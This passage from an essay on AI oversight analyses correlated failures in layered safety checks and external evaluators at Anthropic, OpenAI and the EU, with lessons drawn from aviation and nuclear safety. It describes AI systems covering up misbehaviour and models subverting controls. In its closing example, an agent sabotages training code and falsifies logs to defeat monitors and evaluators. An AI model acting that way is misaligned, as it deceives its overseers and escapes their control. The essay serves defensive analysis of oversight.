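In the two-state example, three layers under one management fail together on 55 occasions in a million, and the first two fail together on 676. Suppose another body takes over the third layer and fails 1% of the time, whatever state the company is in. It will then miss 1% of the 676:

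0.000676 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000068, or about 0.7 in 100,000

This is an eighth of the original 5.5 in 100,000, even though the third layer fails no less often overall. When the first two layers have failed, the company is almost certainly in its poor state, where an inside layer fails 8.2% of the time. An outside layer could therefore fail up to about 8% of the time and still be as useful as an inside one. An outside layer that fails 4% of the time would do about as well as an inside team that fails 0.5% of the time overall, if the ratio between that team's failure rates in the good and poor states stays the same as before.

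An outside layer's independence does not make up for incompetence. If the outsiders miss 90% of problems, all three layers fail together 608 times in a million, 11 times as often as with the original inside layer.

The advantage also depends on the outsiders working equally well when the company is in its poor state. Suppose the company's staff are then too busy to answer questions, so the outsiders fail 5.5% of the time instead of their usual 0.5%. Their overall failure rate is still 1%, but joint failures rise from about 7 to 37 in a million.

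### The parts of independence

A body can be independent in some ways and not in others:

- **Funding:** whether a harsh finding could cost the outsiders money.
- **Access:** whether they can see what they need without relying on the company's goodwill.
- **Choice of method:** whether they decide what to test and how.
- **Staff background:** whether they have the same training, friends and assumptions as the people they check.
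- **Control over publication:** whether the company can remove or delay their findings.
- **Power to stop a release:** whether anything has to happen when they find a problem.

Each of these can be judged by whether the outsiders' work would get worse when the company's did. Managers who can cancel the outsiders' contract might do so during a rushed release, whereas a fixed public grant would not change with the company's finances.

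More access can mean less independence, because outsiders usually get it by staying on good terms with the company. But outsiders with little access can still contribute if they start from different assumptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes Google DeepMind's claim that harmful scheming takes great stealth. It gives the counterexample of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any stealth. The reviewers needed no confidential information to find this example.

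### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and works in Anthropic's offices.

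Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

METR's first major report under high access appeared three weeks later, but Anthropic had a broader right to redact it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and did remove "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The work began in August, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions, but readers have to take much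 of its reasoning on trust.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of a capability index. By this measure, the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If the index was misleading, Anthropic and METR could both have been wrong for the same reason. METR therefore repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4 times. It could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, but the company's index alone would not have revealed this uncertainty.

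METR's conclusions differ in part from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. This is direct evidence that an outsider can find holes that a company's own staff have missed.

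*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from Anthropic, but he points out that it accepts free use of the company's models, which is worth money. He also connects some of METR's grants to investors in Anthropic, though he admits he cannot prove the funders intended the largest of these grants for METR.

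Gyges's funding argument is his least persuasive. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need Anthropic's tokens to survive. His stronger argument is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A company with serious organizational weaknesses has the most reason to do so, so this layer could disappear when it is most needed.

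### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, and each has a particular task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work on this for four months.
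- Transluce, a research laboratory that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it wants to know how well they capture deception and manipulation.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
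- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Some of these tasks could produce the missing evidence about correlated holes. Apollo will check whether training rewarded subversion and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If it found a form of subversion that training had rewarded and monitors could not detect, that would document a case of two layers with a hole in the same place. Goodfire's work is harder to count as an outside layer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

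The restrictions on talking to staff are a more serious weakness. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who was not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

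These restrictions would have mattered in the Hugging Face incident. An assessor who could read internal messages might have told the leaders handling the July outage about the message board that another team had seen in May, but one who tested only the finished model could not have done so. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the point about testing only the finished model, and adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

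Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That disclosure would warn outsiders, though they would not know what the refusal was about.

METR now works inside two of the leading developers. Using the same organization saves effort, because few people have the necessary skills, but any blind spot METR has will affect the checks on both. Irregular's mistake spread to several companies in the same way.

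### The European Commission

The European Commission has powers that none of these evaluators have, and a company cannot cancel them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

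| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | No cash, but free use of models | Rules on disclosing conflicts of interest | Public money |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to each assessor's task | A legal right |
| Choice of method | METR's own, partly with Anthropic's data | Own methods within an agreed scope | Its own |
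| Staff background | Some close ties to AI companies | Some have worked with OpenAI before | Officials and appointed experts |
| Publication | No veto, but some redactions | Redactions, and limits on using interviews | Its own decision, within confidentiality rules |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

The Commission may act too late or lack the knowledge to use its powers well. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over test escapes that the companies had already disclosed. An October article in The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, reports that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest outside layer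 does not guard against the hazard that caused the best-documented failures of 2026. The threat of a fine may still make companies more careful, but nobody yet knows how the Commission will use that threat.

### What an auditor would examine

An evaluator who tests only a model can find a hole without learning that the budget cut that caused it also opened two others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They call it an abstraction error to judge an organization's risk from one component in isolation.

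Outside auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. They would check the company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. To do this they would need training records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. A shared source of weakness would show up in this evidence. For example, an auditor who saw that the testing and monitoring teams had both lost computing power in the same month would have a reason to look for holes in both layers.

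Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more access and a broader view of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do the work that the top two levels require.

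The paper also proposes ways to protect the auditors' independence. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as one does for accounting firms in the United States. Audit findings would lapse when the company changed something they depended on. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, but the proposals would also constrain those organizations.

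Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's researchers on the Hugging Face investigation, raises an objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught models to do well on those tests. Inside and outside evaluators who use the same tests would then fail together, whoever pays them. For now, auditors can probably learn more about a company's procedures than about its models' intentions. For example, ordinary interviews can establish whether anyone in June had the authority to stop a test.

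### How Boeing's regulator lost its independence

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner before it can enter service, so it had the power to stop the release of the Boeing 737 MAX. It approved the aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues recount how Boeing gave MCAS more authority during development and made it depend on a single sensor, and how an assessment found each change acceptable.

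Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus. It chose to modify the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and because airlines could then avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

The same pressure could reach the FAA's layer because Boeing employees did much of the certification analysis on the regulator's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later made public, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Without the race against Airbus, both the Boeing employees who designed MCAS and those who assessed it for the FAA would probably have taken more care. Competitive pressure therefore passes the test for a shared source, even though one of the two layers officially belonged to the government.

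The FAA had reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the two organizations had worked together successfully for decades. Barkett and colleagues argue that trust had replaced independent checking. They also report that FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns, so a larger technical staff might not have been enough.

AI regulators face a similar temptation, because people learn to evaluate advanced models mainly by building them. Barkett and colleagues expect the gap in expertise to widen each year. They recommend evaluators who have independent funding, can get access without the developer's cooperation, and can publish what they find. They base this on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the aviation industry.

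Evaluators who work inside a company could drift as the FAA did. After several years in Anthropic's offices, METR's staff might come to accept the company's assumptions even if no one pressured them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. US regulators move these examiners between banks after a few years, partly to prevent such drift.

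### When an extra layer makes things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards could make a nuclear plant less secure.

One danger is that a new layer introduces a hidden common cause of failure. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as an extra precaution broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. People can create the same problem, since any new guard could turn to theft and would know how the other defences work. In AI, each outside team brings more people and accounts with access to a developer's secrets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Because METR has studied the weaknesses of monitoring at both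 Anthropic and OpenAI, a more successful attacker might learn how to get past the monitors at both.

Sagan's second danger is shirking, a form of reliance in which guards who know that others are watching may pay less attention. The third is that people who feel safer take greater risks. On the night before the Challenger launch, the contractor argued in its written recommendation that if the first seal in a joint did not seat, the second would. The backup helped justify launching in cold weather, but the cold weakened both seals.

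Research on unusually reliable organizations gives a more hopeful picture. In a 1987 study of US aircraft carriers, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described many people listening to and checking the same decisions while aircraft were landing. This overlap helped the crew catch mistakes. Sagan disputed such optimism in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, which documents dangerous incidents with US nuclear weapons that occurred despite many layers of protection.

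Neither side measured how often extra layers help or harm, and their findings are compatible. Sailors on a flight deck can see at once whether a colleague has stopped paying attention, but an AI company's monitoring team may not know how thoroughly an outside evaluator has checked its work. Sagan wanted planners to look for these effects before adding guards, but he did not claim that redundancy always backfires.

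The arithmetic suggests that his warning matters most when an outside layer is weak and people think it is strong. Suppose an outsider who fails 1% of the time joins two inside layers, and the inside staff relax. Each inside layer's failure rate would have to increase tenfold in both states before the company was less safe than with no outsider. If the outsider misses half of all problems, an increase of just over 40% is enough. The company would also lose the whole benefit of this weaker outsider by taking twice as many risks. The danger of overestimating a weak outside layer is a reason to publish its limits as well as its findings.

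### Institutional strength in depth

The nuclear industry has a more developed plan for combining organizations. In 2017, an advisory group to the IAEA published *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27), which applies defence in depth to institutions. The group calls the result "institutional strength in depth".

INSAG-27 describes three subsystems: the industry, the regulator, and stakeholders such as the public, the press and parliament. The first two have several layers of their own. A plant's managers are responsible for its safety. Other operators also review the plant, nationally and through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and the IAEA sends its own teams. The regulator can take outside technical advice, and regulators from other countries examine its work. Stakeholders can put pressure on the industry and the regulator if both are open about what they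 do.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster showed why a country needs more than a formally separate regulator. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. INSAG-27 proposes that every overseer should itself be overseen, so that foreign peers and an informed public still scrutinize a regulator captured by the industry it oversees.

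AI has the beginnings of such a system in its evaluators, the European Commission and an active press, but there is little review of these reviewers. Nobody examines METR the way foreign regulators examine a nuclear regulator, although the inspection body that Brundage and colleagues propose would do something similar. Reviews between companies would also be harder to arrange than in nuclear power, where operators in different countries seldom compete for customers and an accident at one plant damages them all. Anthropic, by contrast, justified its redactions of METR's report as a way to avoid helping other developers.

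Adding institutions does not guarantee that the holes in their layers are unrelated. The UK AI Security Institute had its own test incident after making some of the same choices as the companies it evaluates. INSAG-27 does not estimate how much each institution reduces the risk, so a country or company that adopts INSAG-27 still has to find out what its layers have in common.

### Checking a set of layers for shared sources

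The test for a shared source can serve as the core of a short procedure:

1. Choose one hazard and list every layer that guards against it, with the organization that runs each.
2. Write down what each layer needs in order to work, including people, time, money, information, software and authority.
3. Find anything that two or more layers need, and ask whether improving it alone would strengthen each of them.
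4. Look for cascades and reliance by asking what each layer does if an earlier one has failed, and whether its staff would know.
5. Remove the most important shared sources, or add a layer that doesn't depend on them.
6. Test the layers together and record which ones miss the same problem.

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write the software that trains its next model. An agent could secretly alter this software to give the next model aims that nobody intended. Four layers guard against this hazard.

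| Layer | Run by | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Developer | Time, and ratings from a model of the same family as the agent |
| Automated monitor | Developer | Complete logs, and a model of the same family |
| An engineer's approval of each change | Developer | Time, and skill in reading the code |
| Review of a sample of logs | Outside evaluator | Complete logs, and a model of the same family to read them |

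Three weaknesses each affect more than one layer. Limited time before the release keeps the developer from training the agent more thoroughly and the engineer from reading each change properly. Logs that can be altered weaken both the monitor and the outside evaluator. The model family's blind spot for this kind of sabotage weakens the models' ratings, the monitor and the evaluator's analysis. The outside evaluator therefore shares the last two weaknesses with the developer, even if it has its own funding and complete freedom to publish.

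A cascade is also possible, because an agent that falsified the logs would defeat both the monitor and the evaluator. The engineer may also rely on the monitor and skim any change it has passed.

The developer can fix much of this without adding a layer. It can store the logs where agents cannot reach them. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat logging tools as security-critical, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The evaluator can use another company's model to read the logs, and the engineer can decide on each change before seeing the monitor's result. These changes would not relieve the shortage of time, which only the managers who set the release date can address.

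As the last step, the developer could plant 200 harmless but suspicious changes in a copy of the software. If the monitor misses 20% of them and the engineer misses 30%, about 12 should get past both if their failures are independent. If 30 get past both, either the two layers share a weakness that the list left out or the same changes are hard for both to detect. In either case, the developer should use 15% instead of 6% as its estimate of how often both will miss such a change.
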